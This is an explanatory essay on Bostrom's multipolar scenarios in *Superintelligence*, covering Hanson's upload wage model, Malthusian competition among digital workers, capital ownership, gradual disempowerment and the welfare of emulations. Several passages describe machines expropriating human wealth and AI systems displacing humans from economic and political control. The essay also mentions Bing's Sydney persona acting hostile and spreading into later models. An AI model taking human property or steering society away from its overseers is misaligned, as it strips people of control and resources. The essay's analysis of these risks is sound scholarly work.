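# Bostrom's multipolar scenarios: digital workers, Malthusian competition and the later rise of a single power

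## What is a multipolar outcome, and why would wages fall in it?

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is about what might follow if machines came to think better than people. Most of the book concerns a single system. Bostrom's main worry is that the first superintelligence, a machine intellect far above the human level, could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to let one power dominate all others. It could then set up a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. What happened afterwards would depend almost entirely on that agency's goals.

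In Chapter 11, Bostrom considers a multipolar outcome, a world after the transition in which several powers compete and none is in overall control. The "transition" is his term for the period in which machine intelligence comes to match and then exceed human intelligence. One reason he examines this outcome is that some people hope many systems would keep one another in check, which would ease the control problem (making a superintelligent system do what its makers intend). Another is that such a world might come about without anybody planning it.

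When there are several powers, the outcome depends less on what any one of them wants and more on how they interact, so economics, game theory and evolutionary theory can help analyze it. Bostrom does not expect these fields to yield a precise picture, and he offers his results as possibilities that hold under certain assumptions.

A digital mind is any mind that runs as software. An emulation is a digital mind made by modelling a particular human brain. A subsistence wage just covers a worker's upkeep, which means food and shelter for a human, or hardware and energy for a digital mind. In a Malthusian condition, population has grown until the typical member earns only enough to survive and be replaced.

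Bostrom starts from an economy with little regulation, strong property rights and a moderately rapid arrival of cheap digital minds. With little regulation, nobody limits the copying of digital workers. Strong property rights let whoever pays for a digital worker keep the returns. The moderate pace leaves room for many owners, whereas a very sudden arrival might give one owner everything. He says in a note that he chose this case because it is the easiest to analyze with standard economics, and that it may not be the most likely or the best. He then supposes that machine workers become cheaper and more capable than people in virtually every job, and concludes that market wages fall, possibly below what a human needs to live.

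### The lawyer who agrees to be copied

The model comes from the economist Robin Hanson. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he supposed that writing a human-level mind from scratch would be very hard, but that scanning a brain and running a good enough model of its parts would be feasible. He called the result an upload. Nobody needs to understand how an upload works to run it, just as a programmer can move an old program to a new machine without knowing what every line does.

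Hanson's central example is a contract lawyer who is already an upload. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start with her skills and little else. She is neutral about having more people like herself around. He thinks she might well agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which depends on whether a contract lawyer's earnings cover some minimum standard of living. If the going wage is well above that minimum, the copy doesn't need a gift to get started, because a lender can advance the price of the new hardware and the copy can repay the debt and still be glad to exist.

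The offer is then repeated. Each new lawyer adds to the supply and lowers the wage a little, and the copying stops only when the wage reaches the lowest income at which she would still accept the offer. Most uploads may find the idea repellent, but the few who accept can fill the whole profession if nobody stops them. In an ordinary labour market, the person willing to work for the least can take only one job, so she hardly affects anyone else. Copying removes that limit, so the least demanding competent worker sets the wage for all.

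Hanson added several qualifications. Early uploads would lack ordinary bodies. A profession full of near-identical minds might do badly at work that needs variety. People learn most jobs from their co-workers, which takes time. A family of copies might also agree to limit its numbers to keep its wages up. Most of these would slow the fall in wages. Such an agreement could stop the fall in a given trade, but only if no rival family undercut it.

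The bioethicist James Hughes had called the scenario a dismal utopia. In their email exchange, *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), Hanson stressed that his argument requires uploads to be much cheaper than people, but not more capable. He added that keeping upload wages far above the cost of making an upload would require preventing the vast majority of uploads from existing. He presented the fall in wages as a forecast, not a recommendation.

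### A growth model with machine workers

The economic argument does not depend on the lawyer's consent. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* presents a formal model in which the wage is the same whether machine workers are free agents repaying their debts or someone's property.

He begins with a standard production function, Y = A·L^h·K^k·M^c. Output Y depends on general technology A, labour L, ordinary computers M, and all other capital K, which includes factories and education. The exponents h, k and c, which economists call output shares, measure how much each input contributes. Labour is the sum of human workers and any machines intelligent enough to replace them.

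Investors put money into each kind of capital until its return matches the interest rate. Because computer prices keep falling, a computer bought today will be worth much less next year, so its earnings have to cover both the interest and the loss in value. If the interest rate and the rate of price decline are steady, a computer's earnings are a fixed fraction of its price, so they halve when the price halves.

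While machine workers are too expensive to build, they don't affect human wages, which rise with output per head. Once machine workers are worth building, investors build them until one more would earn the same as any other computer. A human doing the same work can then charge no more than the machine's work costs, and from then on human wages fall in step with the price of computers.

The same set-up gives the growth rate of the economy:

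growth of output = (a + h·n + c·p) / (1 − k − c)

Here a is the growth rate of general technology, n is that of the human population, and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson chose values he considered conservative: a = 1% a year, n = 1.5%, and computer prices that halve every two years, which makes p about 0.347. He set the shares at h = .25, k = .5 and c = .02. The numerator is then .01 + .00375 + .0069, or about .0207. Dividing by .48 gives growth of 4.3% a year, close to the rate at which the world economy had long been growing.

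If machines replace labour, the human share h drops to zero and the computer share rises to .27. The numerator becomes .01 + .0936, the denominator shrinks to .23, and growth jumps to 45% a year. The denominator shrinks because factories can now produce labour, which used to grow only as fast as people had children. The numerator rises because the fast decline in computer prices now affects 27% of the economy, up from 2%.

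Hanson also tried a variation in which only humans do some jobs, perhaps because customers see being served by a real person as a sign of status. If those jobs keep a share of .05, the economy still grows very fast, though slightly less so, and human wages rise instead of falling. The wage figures below follow from his equations.

| Case | h | c | Growth per year | Output doubles in | Human wage |
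|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines cannot replace labour | .25 | .02 | 4.3% | 16 years | rises 2.8% a year |
| Machines can fill every job | 0 | .27 | 45% | 18 months | halves every two years |
| Some jobs stay human | .05 | .22 | 31% | 27 months | rises nearly 30% a year |

The very large gap between the last two rows depends entirely on whether people keep spending a twentieth of everything on one another's work.

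In a more realistic version, computers take over jobs one at a time, starting where the human advantage is smallest. The results still hold, and wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices, unless the human advantage grows without limit as computers approach the last few jobs. In that case, wages can keep rising. The takeover can also be quick; in one of Hanson's examples, machines go from doing a quarter of all job types to three quarters in four years.

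The growth rates deserve less trust than the mechanism. When Hanson let technology improve with production experience, lowering the human share from .25 to .241 cut the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and a model that sensitive is poorly suited to forecasting. He also cited a projection from historical trends that gave a median date of around 2025, with large uncertainty, for the economy to start doubling every year or two. This had not happened by late 2026.

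### Horses

Bostrom makes the same point with horses. Machinery has eliminated many trades, but overall it has complemented human labour, making workers more productive and raising average pay. Carriages and ploughs likewise made horses more useful, but cars and tractors later replaced horses.

The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, even as the railway and the telegraph arrived, according to a 2015 essay by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee quoted in Fabius Maximus' *Lessons for us about AI from the horse apocalypse* (2017). An observer in 1900 could have cited those sixty years of growth as evidence that new technology was good for horses.

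Bostrom gives about 26 million American horses in 1915, 2 million by the early 1950s, and just under 10 million in a recent count. The middle figure looks wrong. Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, lists 26.5 million horses and mules together for 1915, 7.6 million for 1950, 4.3 million for 1955 and 3.1 million for 1960, so the fall took about a decade longer than Bostrom says. The size of the recovery is uncertain because the later figures come from different kinds of survey. A horse-industry study found 9.2 million horses in 2003, while the Department of Agriculture, which counted only animals on farms above a certain income, found 3.75 million in 2002. Kilby considers the industry figure more complete. Bostrom is still right that the population fell by almost nine tenths and then partly recovered because richer Americans took up riding for pleasure.

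The history of the horse shows that labour can complement technology for a long time and still be replaced by it later. Whether this will happen to people depends on whether machines can really do everything people do. Bostrom calls the analogy inexact because nobody has yet built a complete substitute for a horse. If a cheap device ran on hay and looked, felt and behaved exactly like a horse, demand for living horses would probably drop further, so this difference makes the human case look worse. Unlike horses, people own capital and can organise politically, but these advantages affect income from sources other than work.

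### Work that people want people to do

Just as people still keep horses for recreational riding, Bostrom suggests that customers may still want handmade goods and human athletes, artists, lovers and leaders, even where a machine would do as well. Some might object to machine work on religious or ideological grounds. Others might care about what the worker experiences, as a concert audience might like to know that the pianist hears the music. Bostrom is unsure how far these preferences would extend. If the machine-made version were good enough, people might come to prefer it, and makers might also build machines that have the relevant experiences.

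This is the h = .05 row of Hanson's model, and economists have lately been debating whether it is plausible. The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects spending to move towards what he calls the relational sector, where the human provider is part of what the customer is buying. He attributes this demand to a desire for exclusivity and status, which more abundant machine goods would not satisfy. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* is more doubtful that this can keep labour's share of income high. Many other things may also stay scarce and valuable, and people who spend an evening at a human performance give up time for machine-made pleasures that may be far better in every other respect.

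A question put to Imas on the Dwarkesh Podcast raised another way money could leave the human economy. People pay one another for services they want from a human, such as a barista's, but they also buy machine-made goods. The money they spend on those goods is unlikely to come back, because only humans want such services. The human share of the economy would then shrink.

Pay can still rise while labour's share shrinks. In Hanson's model, the wage is labour's share of output divided among the human workers. If output per person doubles every couple of years while the share falls by a third, people earn more. So Forethought could be right about labour's share, and Imas could still be right that human work remains well paid.

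### Comparative advantage

Many economists would object to an earlier step in Bostrom's argument. Under the principle of comparative advantage, two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialise in the work that requires it to give up the least other output. On this view, people will always have something to sell.

*Superintelligence 17*, a post for an online reading group on the book, quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects smart machines to remain complements to people, though the people they complement will change. A doctor would become a therapist, friend and motivational coach. Those who work well with machines would become very rich and hire the rest as something like personal servants, who would also earn a fair amount. This argument depends largely on rich people wanting human company, which Bostrom already allows for. The post's reply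 is that if machines can do everything, it is hard to see a human earning more than a machine costs to run.

An example with invented numbers shows why the principle is less reassuring than it seems. Suppose an hour of machine time costs one cent and yields either 100 pages of text or 20 baskets of vegetables, while a person can produce one page or one basket in an hour. The person should grow vegetables, because a basket trades for five pages, five times what the person could write in the same hour. But a basket sells for only a twentieth of a cent, so despite the gain from trade, the person's hourly wage is too low to survive on.

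In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) makes this reply in general form and then asks what would push wages so low. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can substitute for human workers in all tasks. Adding AGI workers is like adding people, in that each extra worker contributes less if the tools and land stay the same. In the short run wages could fall because computer hardware multiplies faster than railways and factories. Barnett thinks they could also rise for years, since AGI would help build factories and invent better methods.

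Barnett's pessimism is about the long run. Technology cannot keep improving forever, since even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10 to the power of 129 over 30,000 years. Once progress slows, land and energy limit output, and adding workers lowers wages. In the old Malthusian economy, wages could not stay below subsistence, because people who could not afford food died and the labour supply shrank until wages recovered. When machines compete for the same work, wages can fall to the cost of maintaining a machine, which may be far less than a human needs to live. Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance that they will within 100.

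*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) starts from assumptions similar to Bostrom's but reaches a more optimistic result, that total wages end up no lower than before AGI arrived. In Restrepo's model, as in Bostrom's account, AGI can do any work given enough computing power, and a worker's wage can never exceed the value of the computing power needed to replace that worker. Labour's share of income still goes to zero, because computing power keeps growing and the number of people does not.

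Restrepo's proof is a thought experiment. If a small cross-section of the workforce were put in a zone without AGI and produced exactly as before, they would earn their old wages. If a competitive market keeps them outside the zone, they must be worth at least as much there. This is the strongest version of the comparative-advantage argument, because it implies that wages don't fall below their old level as well as that there are gains from trade. It applies to workers as a group. Restrepo expects some workers to suffer sudden losses when machines take over the last task they are good at, especially if the pace of automation depends on better algorithms rather than on scarce computing power.

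Restrepo's proof assumes, as he states, that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. But people in the zone also need land to grow food. If data centres and power plants can outbid them for it, they cannot go on producing as before, and the wage floor no longer holds. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, since AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. Barnett thinks that expansion eventually runs out. Hanson's model supports Barnett here, because its shares add up to .77, so doubling every input less than doubles output and some unnamed factor limits production. Bostrom's prediction of wages below human subsistence therefore requires capable machines that are also very cheap to run compared with feeding a person, and competition for land or energy is the most plausible way for that to come about.

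Finally, the forum post *AGI will not make labor worthless* objects that workers have received 50–60% of output for at least 200 years, through every previous wave of machinery. Hanson's model also produces a constant labour share until machines can replace workers entirely, so this history is consistent with both views.

Current US employment figures also cannot isolate the effect of AI, because they are totals for the whole economy, but they show no general collapse in the demand for human work. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, although employers shed 6,000 jobs and hourly pay rose by only 3.0%, less than prices did. The rate is low partly because people left the labour market. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports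 that the labour force shrank by a million over the year.

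## Could people live well without wages?

The two advantages that people have over horses, capital and political organisation, could keep them fed after the market stops paying for their work.

### Living off capital

Owners of capital have long received about 30% of the world's income, and workers the other 70%, as wages. Bostrom counts machine workers as capital, so if they replace human labour completely, capital's share approaches 100% of a far larger world income. As long as people own the capital, humanity as a whole becomes enormously rich without anyone earning a wage.

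The economist Philip Trammell explains in *Capital in the 22nd Century* why piling up capital has not already had this effect. A third hammer is little use to a worker with two hands, so each extra piece of capital earns less than the last, and workers become more valuable. Capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20 and 40% for most of their history. If machines can do the work themselves, the supply of workers no longer limits what extra capital can earn, and the owners' share can keep rising.

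Owners would gain roughly in proportion to what they own, so even modest savings could turn into a fortune. But people without savings would gain nothing this way, and they are common even in rich countries. Bostrom notes that 30% of Danes and Swedes report negative wealth, many of them young middle-class people with student loans or credit card debt. According to Trammell, about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The richest 1% of American households hold 54% of the publicly traded shares that households own, and the poorer half hold 1%. The poorer half also keep about half their wealth in housing, and owning a cheap house doesn't give them a stake in robot production.

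Pensions could support some people who own little. A scheme that holds investments would gain from the boom. But many European schemes pay pensioners out of current workers' contributions, so they would lose their income when mass unemployment arrived. The newly rich might also give money away, and even a tiny fraction of a vast fortune could support many people. Governments could tax profits or sell public land. *Superintelligence 17* quotes a proposal to buy every citizen a diversified portfolio of shares at 18, with a temporary ban on selling it.

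An annual pension of $90,000 for each of 7 billion people would cost $630 trillion, about ten times the world's output when Bostrom wrote. But world output grew about nineteenfold during the twentieth century. After two more centuries of growth at that rate, the pension would cost about 3% of output, and machine intelligence might allow output to reach that level much sooner.

Collecting the taxes to support people without wages may be harder than affording that support. Trammell expects taxes on capital to drive investment abroad more than they do now, because a factory that needs no workers can be built anywhere. High taxes would then require international agreement, and any country that stayed out could attract a great deal of capital. Bostrom's calculation assumes a constant population, which he doubts would last.

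### Why prosperity might be temporary

The human population has grown a thousandfold over the past 9,000 years. Bostrom argues that for nearly all that time, economic growth increased the number of people rather than their average income. When plague or war killed many people, the survivors had more land and ate better, but then they raised more children until the gain was gone. Output has outpaced population growth only since the Industrial Revolution.

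Bostrom thinks the small families now common in rich countries, which seem to contradict this account, are temporary. With contraception, a sex drive is no longer enough to produce children, so natural selection now favours people who directly want large families. Culture can raise birth rates faster than genetic change can, and he gives the example of the Hutterites, a religious community that encourages large families and is growing quickly. If technology stopped improving, such groups would eventually fill the world and bring back subsistence incomes. Settling space would only delay this because, as a commenter on *Superintelligence 17* points out, the volume people can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and exponential population growth always overtakes that eventually.

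Among humans, the process would take many generations. Software can copy itself in minutes.

Suppose, for illustration, that the number of digital minds doubles every week and output doubles every 18 months, as it does in Hanson's growth model once machines fill every job. After ten weeks there are 2^10, or 1,024, times as many minds. Since 18 months is about 78 weeks, output has grown by a factor of 2^(10/78), or about 9%. Income per mind has fallen more than 900-fold. Even if the copying then stopped, output would have to grow for almost 15 years to restore the old income per mind.

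In practice, each copy needs a computer to run on, so a shortage of hardware might stop the copying much sooner. The shortage would not keep incomes high for long, because copying would resume as new computers became available, as it does with Hanson's lawyer.

### Clans that spend, multiply or save

Bostrom uses a simple model to ask whether private property could stop this poverty from spreading. Clans start with different amounts of wealth and set their own policies. Some spend everything, and their members must then live on wages or die. Others invest but reproduce without limit, so their members grow poorer until the clan can grow only as fast as its wealth. More cautious clans grow more slowly than their capital, so their members get richer. If nobody redistributes wealth, poverty stays within the clans whose policies produce it.

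An example with invented numbers shows the effect of redistribution. Two clans each start with ten members and a fixed total income of 100. One stays the same size while the other grows to 990 members. If each clan lives on its own income, members of the small clan receive 10 each and members of the large clan about 0.1. If they pool their income, everyone gets 0.2. Pooling cuts the small clan's income per member by 98% but only about doubles the large clan's, and that gain disappears once the large clan's population doubles again. Bostrom says that in the extreme case everyone is equally poor.

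Bostrom acknowledges that the poor in this model did not choose their position, since somebody else created them without enough money to live on. A society that refuses to help them punishes them for their creators' decision. Limits on reproduction would avoid this, but somebody would have to enforce those limits everywhere.

Bostrom imagines most humans as idle and very poor, living on meagre savings or state subsidies amid technology they cannot afford. They would be idle because working would cost them more than it earned. For example, an hour's labour might earn one cent but make a person eat two cents' more food.

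In *Superintelligence 18*, the reading group's next post, Katja Grace thinks this outcome is possible but not especially likely. People would do well as long as they owned some capital, kept most of it and did not multiply too fast, and Grace thinks none of these conditions is very likely to fail. Doubting that the population would grow too fast is reasonable for at least the first few generations, since humans cannot copy themselves. Whether people could keep their property is more contentious.

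### Can human owners keep their share?

An investor who is also skilled, such as the founder of a company, can often earn a higher return than someone who only supplies money. Bostrom suspects that machines would have this advantage over people. If so, machines would grow richer faster than people, and the machines' share of the economy would approach 100%. This would not happen if the control problem were completely solved, because people could then have machines manage their savings at no cost and with perfect loyalty, and would earn the same return as machines.

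Paul Christiano is more hopeful in *Machine intelligence and capital*. He argues that someone who owns 1% of the world's resources also owns about 1% of its machines and collects 1% of what they earn, so they can keep that share by reinvesting. But this assumes that 1% of the machines share the owner's values and keep sharing them as they multiply, which comes close to assuming that the control problem is solved.

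A historical case counts against Christiano's view. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, points out that Europe's landowning aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and political power, and lost its dominance within 100 to 200 years, peacefully in many countries. The new fortunes came from factories and railways, which the landowners understood poorly and often could not buy into. Even if only 1% of the wealth in each round of investment goes to newcomers, the original owners' share halves after 69 rounds, and Beren thinks the real percentage is far larger. Owners may also lose control well before they lose ownership, because managers know much more about a business than its shareholders do.

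The comparison is incomplete because factory owners could already hold property in their own names, while machines would first need a legal right to own it or a way to control it without one. Beren accepts that there is little commercial reason to build fully independent AI agents, and recommends preventing them from arising.

People can grow richer even as their share of the economy shrinks. Suppose, again for illustration, that people begin by owning everything, that the economy grows 45% a year, and that their share falls by a tenth each year. After 20 years they own only 12% of the economy, but they are about 200 times richer. Bostrom and Beren both think something like this could happen, so people might live very comfortably while losing most of their economic influence.

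All this assumes that property rights hold. Bostrom writes that if machines found ways to take human wealth, people, who think more slowly, might lose everything almost before they noticed. He credits the researcher Carl Shulman with a related worry. If the digital world ran a thousand times faster than the human one, 50,000 digital years would pass in 50 years of a person's life. Even a 0.01% risk, in each of those years, of a disaster that wiped out human savings would add up to a 99% chance of losing them.

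### Benefits and votes for copies

Bostrom's political safeguard assumes that humans run the government. Christiano thinks that machines able to argue as persuasively as people would probably win significant political representation, at least in some countries. Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) examines what would follow if such minds had moral claims as strong as ours.

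If every digital mind could claim a universal basic income, new copies would soon exhaust the budget, and an equal payment would fall below what a human needs to live. Dividing the money according to how much good it does would favour digital minds even more. If the energy that supports one person for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much digital life as human life. With equal voting rights, the copies would soon form a huge majority, with power over welfare payments and the property laws that protect human savings.

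According to a comment on *Superintelligence 17*, most people think that everyone should be able to vote, that almost everyone should be free to have children, and that nobody should be able to buy an election. A society can't have all three when people can buy copies and the copies can vote.

Shulman and Bostrom imagine humans who could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste. Societies would surely restrict such reproduction, so similar restrictions on digital minds need not be discriminatory. Anyone making a new mind might have to deposit enough money to support it or get one of a limited number of permits. People who copied themselves might have to share their one vote with the copies.

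Commenters on *Superintelligence 18* worked out a similar scheme, in which a family of copies shares one vote and one basic income and must support its own members. The scheme runs into trouble when the copies diverge. A copy that can never leave is at the mercy of the rest of the family, but if copies can leave freely and claim their own votes, the scheme limits very little.

Shulman and Bostrom also consider dividing the world's resources so that humans keep 0.01% and the rest goes to digital minds that get far more wellbeing out of them. If total wellbeing is what matters, this is almost as good as giving those minds everything. Humans might also find it at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because the economy would be so large. The harder problem is making the bargain last once digital minds are far more numerous than humans and think faster. One option is to design a large majority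 of the digital minds to want to uphold it. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether designing minds to consent in this way would be wrong, but note that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences anyway.

### Gradual disempowerment

Both safeguards might fail even if nobody steals anything and machines never get the vote. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also serve people because they can't function without human work and thought, a dependence that is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

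Businesses make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. Once AI can do that work, competition pushes people out of decision-making too, since a firm that waits for human approval will be slower than one that does not. Employers and students stop investing in skills that machines may soon have, which speeds up the change. People might remain rich while most economic activity served purposes other than theirs. In a worse case, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities.

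Ideas and customs have always needed people to survive and spread, and those that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems write, choose and respond to much of what circulates, a harmful idea could keep spreading without human help. An early and mostly harmless example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Conversations with it went viral and ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can make models from other companies behave similarly.

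States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that depends on taxes has reason to keep its citizens educated and productive. Kulveit and colleagues compare future states with rentier states, which are funded largely by oil or similar income and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and relied on automated police would need its people even less. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted, interpreted and enforced the laws.

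Using the state to fix a problem in the economy may make things worse. If the state taxes AI profits to support people without jobs, they rely on it for their income, but it no longer needs their taxes. The pension Bostrom proposes to replace wages could therefore weaken the political influence people would need to keep receiving it.

Kulveit and colleagues describe people giving up control one convenient step at a time. This requires no theft or plan to seize power, unlike the expropriation Bostrom mentions, in which machines take human property. Bostrom does consider very weak humans who appoint AI agents to manage their affairs and represent them politically, but he assumes that property rights survive. Commenters on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* debate whether giving every person a loyal AI representative would be enough. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual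 systems is not enough, since each could do what its user asked while society drifted away from what people want.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario treats technology as the driving force and leaves out organised opposition. The scenario's feedback always makes matters worse, whereas real societies also react against changes they dislike. The objection is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and expect those who resist to lose out to those who do not. Their reasoning works well for a single company but is weaker for a law that binds every company, although countries with such a law would still face pressure from rivals without one.

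Trammell also thinks democracy could survive without human labour, though not automatically. People can have political power because they can cause serious damage, even if they are no longer needed for production. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied under the essay that this protects people poorly, because biological weapons are more dangerous to people than to a state that runs on machines. Such a state would also have a reason to keep its human population small and easy to guard.

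Two papers from 2026 extend the thesis. *Who's in Charge?*, a study of how people use language models, suggests that the process could start before machines replace anyone. Workers will probably first compete with people who use AI assistants, who may win if they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well. *Memetic Capture* treats culture as the starting point because it shapes the values people bring to politics and business. Its evidence is the effect of social media algorithms on politics, for which it cites a single work from 2014, so the claim that culture comes first remains largely theoretical.

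*Position* (2026), a paper arguing for a "token tax" on AI, urges governments to act before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. In support, it wrongly claims that most people in oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both countries spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say in government. This suggests that people can lose political influence without losing their income, at least while rulers still see a reason to pay them.

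The dispute over what to do now depends largely on whether the loss of human influence would be permanent. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from powerful AI, and that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss to become effectively irreversible. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of getting it back. Heavy dependence on AI does not prove that either condition is met. A country might rely on machines for nearly all its work and still be able to change how it uses them, as long as its courts, police and army answer to voters.

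## What would life be like for digital workers, and would they be conscious?

When Bostrom works out who would be rich or poor, he counts digital workers as capital, like tractors. Their welfare matters only if they are conscious, but in that case it may matter more than anything that happens to humans, because there could be so many more of them. He starts with emulations, whose lives are the easiest to imagine, and assumes that owners and employers do whatever is most profitable.

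### Voluntary slavery

Bostrom doubts that it matters much whether the law treats these workers as property or as free employees. A free worker on a subsistence wage would spend all of it on the same hardware and energy that an owner would buy for a slave, so neither worker would have anything left over.

If regulation pushed wages above subsistence, investors would do best by copying workers who were happy to hand the surplus back to them. Bostrom calls such workers voluntary slaves. Investors could search among existing humans for someone compliant to copy, and perhaps edit the copy. Bostrom also supposes that motivation selection, which means choosing or shaping what a digital mind wants, has presumably been perfected by then, though searching for a compliant person would require much less. This is a bolder assumption than he makes about human savings, where he allows that the control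 problem may still be unsolved.

One commenter on *Superintelligence 18*, almost certainly Robin Hanson (another participant calls him "Robin"), objects that a low wage is nothing like slavery. He points out that most people who ever lived were poor, but they did not typically live like slaves. According to another comment in the thread, workers near subsistence would have little to donate, so nobody would bother to select for generosity. That is true of the basic case, but Bostrom considers donations only for workers who earn more than subsistence.

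In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson distinguishes between control of a worker's pain, actions and income. Bostrom's comparison covers only income. A plantation owner controlled all three and used the threat of pain to force people to work. A debtor owes part of their income but otherwise chooses where to work and live. Hanson expects most "ems", his word for emulations, to be more like debtors, because total control works badly in complex jobs that need initiative and care.

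He adds that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. The southern figure is far too low, since enslaved people made up about a third of the population of the slave states in 1860, but the error doesn't undermine his distinction. He concedes, though, that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved em could fill every job in which slavery was efficient, just as copies of one willing lawyer could fill her profession.

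### Casual death

Raising and training a human worker takes 15 to 30 years. Copying a trained emulation takes about as long as loading a program, so an employer could create workers when demand rose and delete them when it fell. Bostrom thinks employers might also delete workers who were tired. If an emulation needs eight hours of sleep in every 24, an employer could get 50% more work from the same computer by replacing it each evening with a copy saved that morning. Employers might also reset workers in sensitive posts before they had time to conspire. Many workers might live for only one day, as they experience time.

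If a fresh copy of a worker starts each day, it remembers nothing of the previous day's work, so it could not write a book. A shop assistant, though, might need to remember only the last twenty minutes. Bostrom expects some workers to run for years with coaches and assessors, so that the best can serve as templates for millions of copies a day. Carl Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests saving a worker's state at regular intervals to find the moment when it was most productive.

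Hanson describes this kind of economy at length in *The Age of Em* (2016). The blogger Scott Alexander explains in *Book Review: Age of Em* (2016) that one em might take a holiday every day while a thousand copies, made each morning, work for 24 hours and then disappear. Every copy remembers a life of constant leisure, yet 99.9% of the workforce is working at any moment. Hanson thinks many copies would last only about an hour. He cites research showing that people's mental performance falls by about 0.1% a minute and recovers ten times as fast when they rest, so it makes sense to design tasks that end before the worker needs a break.

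Hanson expects ems to take deletion lightly, since a thousand nearly identical copies may survive. Those who felt differently would not volunteer. Bostrom expects employers to avoid anyone who dreads death, because dread lowers productivity. His typical worker wakes up rested and eager to begin, with memories of graduating top of the class, followed by a holiday and a rousing speech. This selection explains why the workers would not object to deletion, but employers would choose calm workers whether or not deletion harmed them.

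### Would the work be pleasant?

Most people say they are fairly happy. Bostrom (2017), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, cites the World Values Survey, in which the average answer is 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. Studies of how often people feel good or bad give a similar result, about 0.52 on a scale from –1 to 1.

Bostrom thinks these figures are weak evidence about emulations. An owner could adjust a worker's mood directly, with the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery, so the mood need not depend on the worker's hours or surroundings. Owners would choose whichever mood produced the most work. People are usually content, which suggests that mild contentment was useful to their hunter-gatherer ancestors, but it may not be the most productive mood for a digital worker. Cheerfulness may also have spread because it was a sign to others of good health and standing. In that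 case, people are more cheerful than their work requires, and an owner might remove the excess.

In the bleak case, the most productive attitude is an anxious determination to avoid mistakes. Bostrom compares this life to running on a steep treadmill with no break until death, 49 years away. In the pleasant case, the best workers are joyfully eager. They never fall ill, and they work in mountain palaces or beside lagoons, because virtual scenery is cheap. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* points out that employers would provide the scenery only if it did not distract anyone. Bostrom does not say which case is more likely, but he says it would be very valuable if somebody could intervene when things went badly, and if workers could choose death when their lives became worse than not existing.

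The nearest human evidence is about whether fear makes skilled people more productive. Hanson argues that employers in advanced industries hardly ever inflict pain, which suggests that it doesn't work. His fellow economist Bryan Caplan replies, in a critique of the book for Econlib, that employers avoid it because free workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit and feared execution, built the bomb quickly.

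Hanson and Caplan continued the argument in Econlib (2016). Hanson said that ems are best compared to the few hundred most productive people alive, and that threats of pain don't drive those people. Caplan answered that those people are also free to leave. He added that slave owners often couldn't tell how much a slave could do, so harsh quotas led to a lot of useless punishment. An owner with thousands of copies of the same worker would know exactly what to demand. This is a good reason to think that terror would work better on ems than it did on people. The Soviet example is weaker evidence, because it shows that frightened scientists can do excellent work but not that they would have done less without fear.

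Alexander thinks owners would have better ways to motivate workers than fear. They could give every worker the equivalent of a powerful stimulant without its side effects, and control the brain's reward centre directly. The worker might be unable to want anything except to finish the task, and might feel wonderful. Anyone who finds this horrible must care about something besides how the worker feels. Bostrom accepts in a note that an outcome could be deeply objectionable even if every worker were constantly pleased with it.

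### Unconscious outsourcers

Bostrom expects artificial minds to succeed emulations. These minds may not need pleasure or pain, and an explicit numerical measure of how well things are going might motivate them better. He then considers a more extreme possibility, an economy in which no worker is conscious.

Suppose researchers learn to separate the parts of an emulated mind and connect them to parts taken from others. Parts that follow a common standard work with more partners, so they earn more, and standardisation spreads. An emulation could then hire a specialised module for arithmetic, later another to put its thoughts into words, and finally one that reads its goals and makes its decisions. Emulations that insist on doing their own thinking would be less efficient, and if resources flow from the less efficient to the more efficient, they would eventually disappear. The result might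 be what Bostrom calls "A Disneyland without children", a society of astonishing wealth and technology with nobody there to enjoy it.

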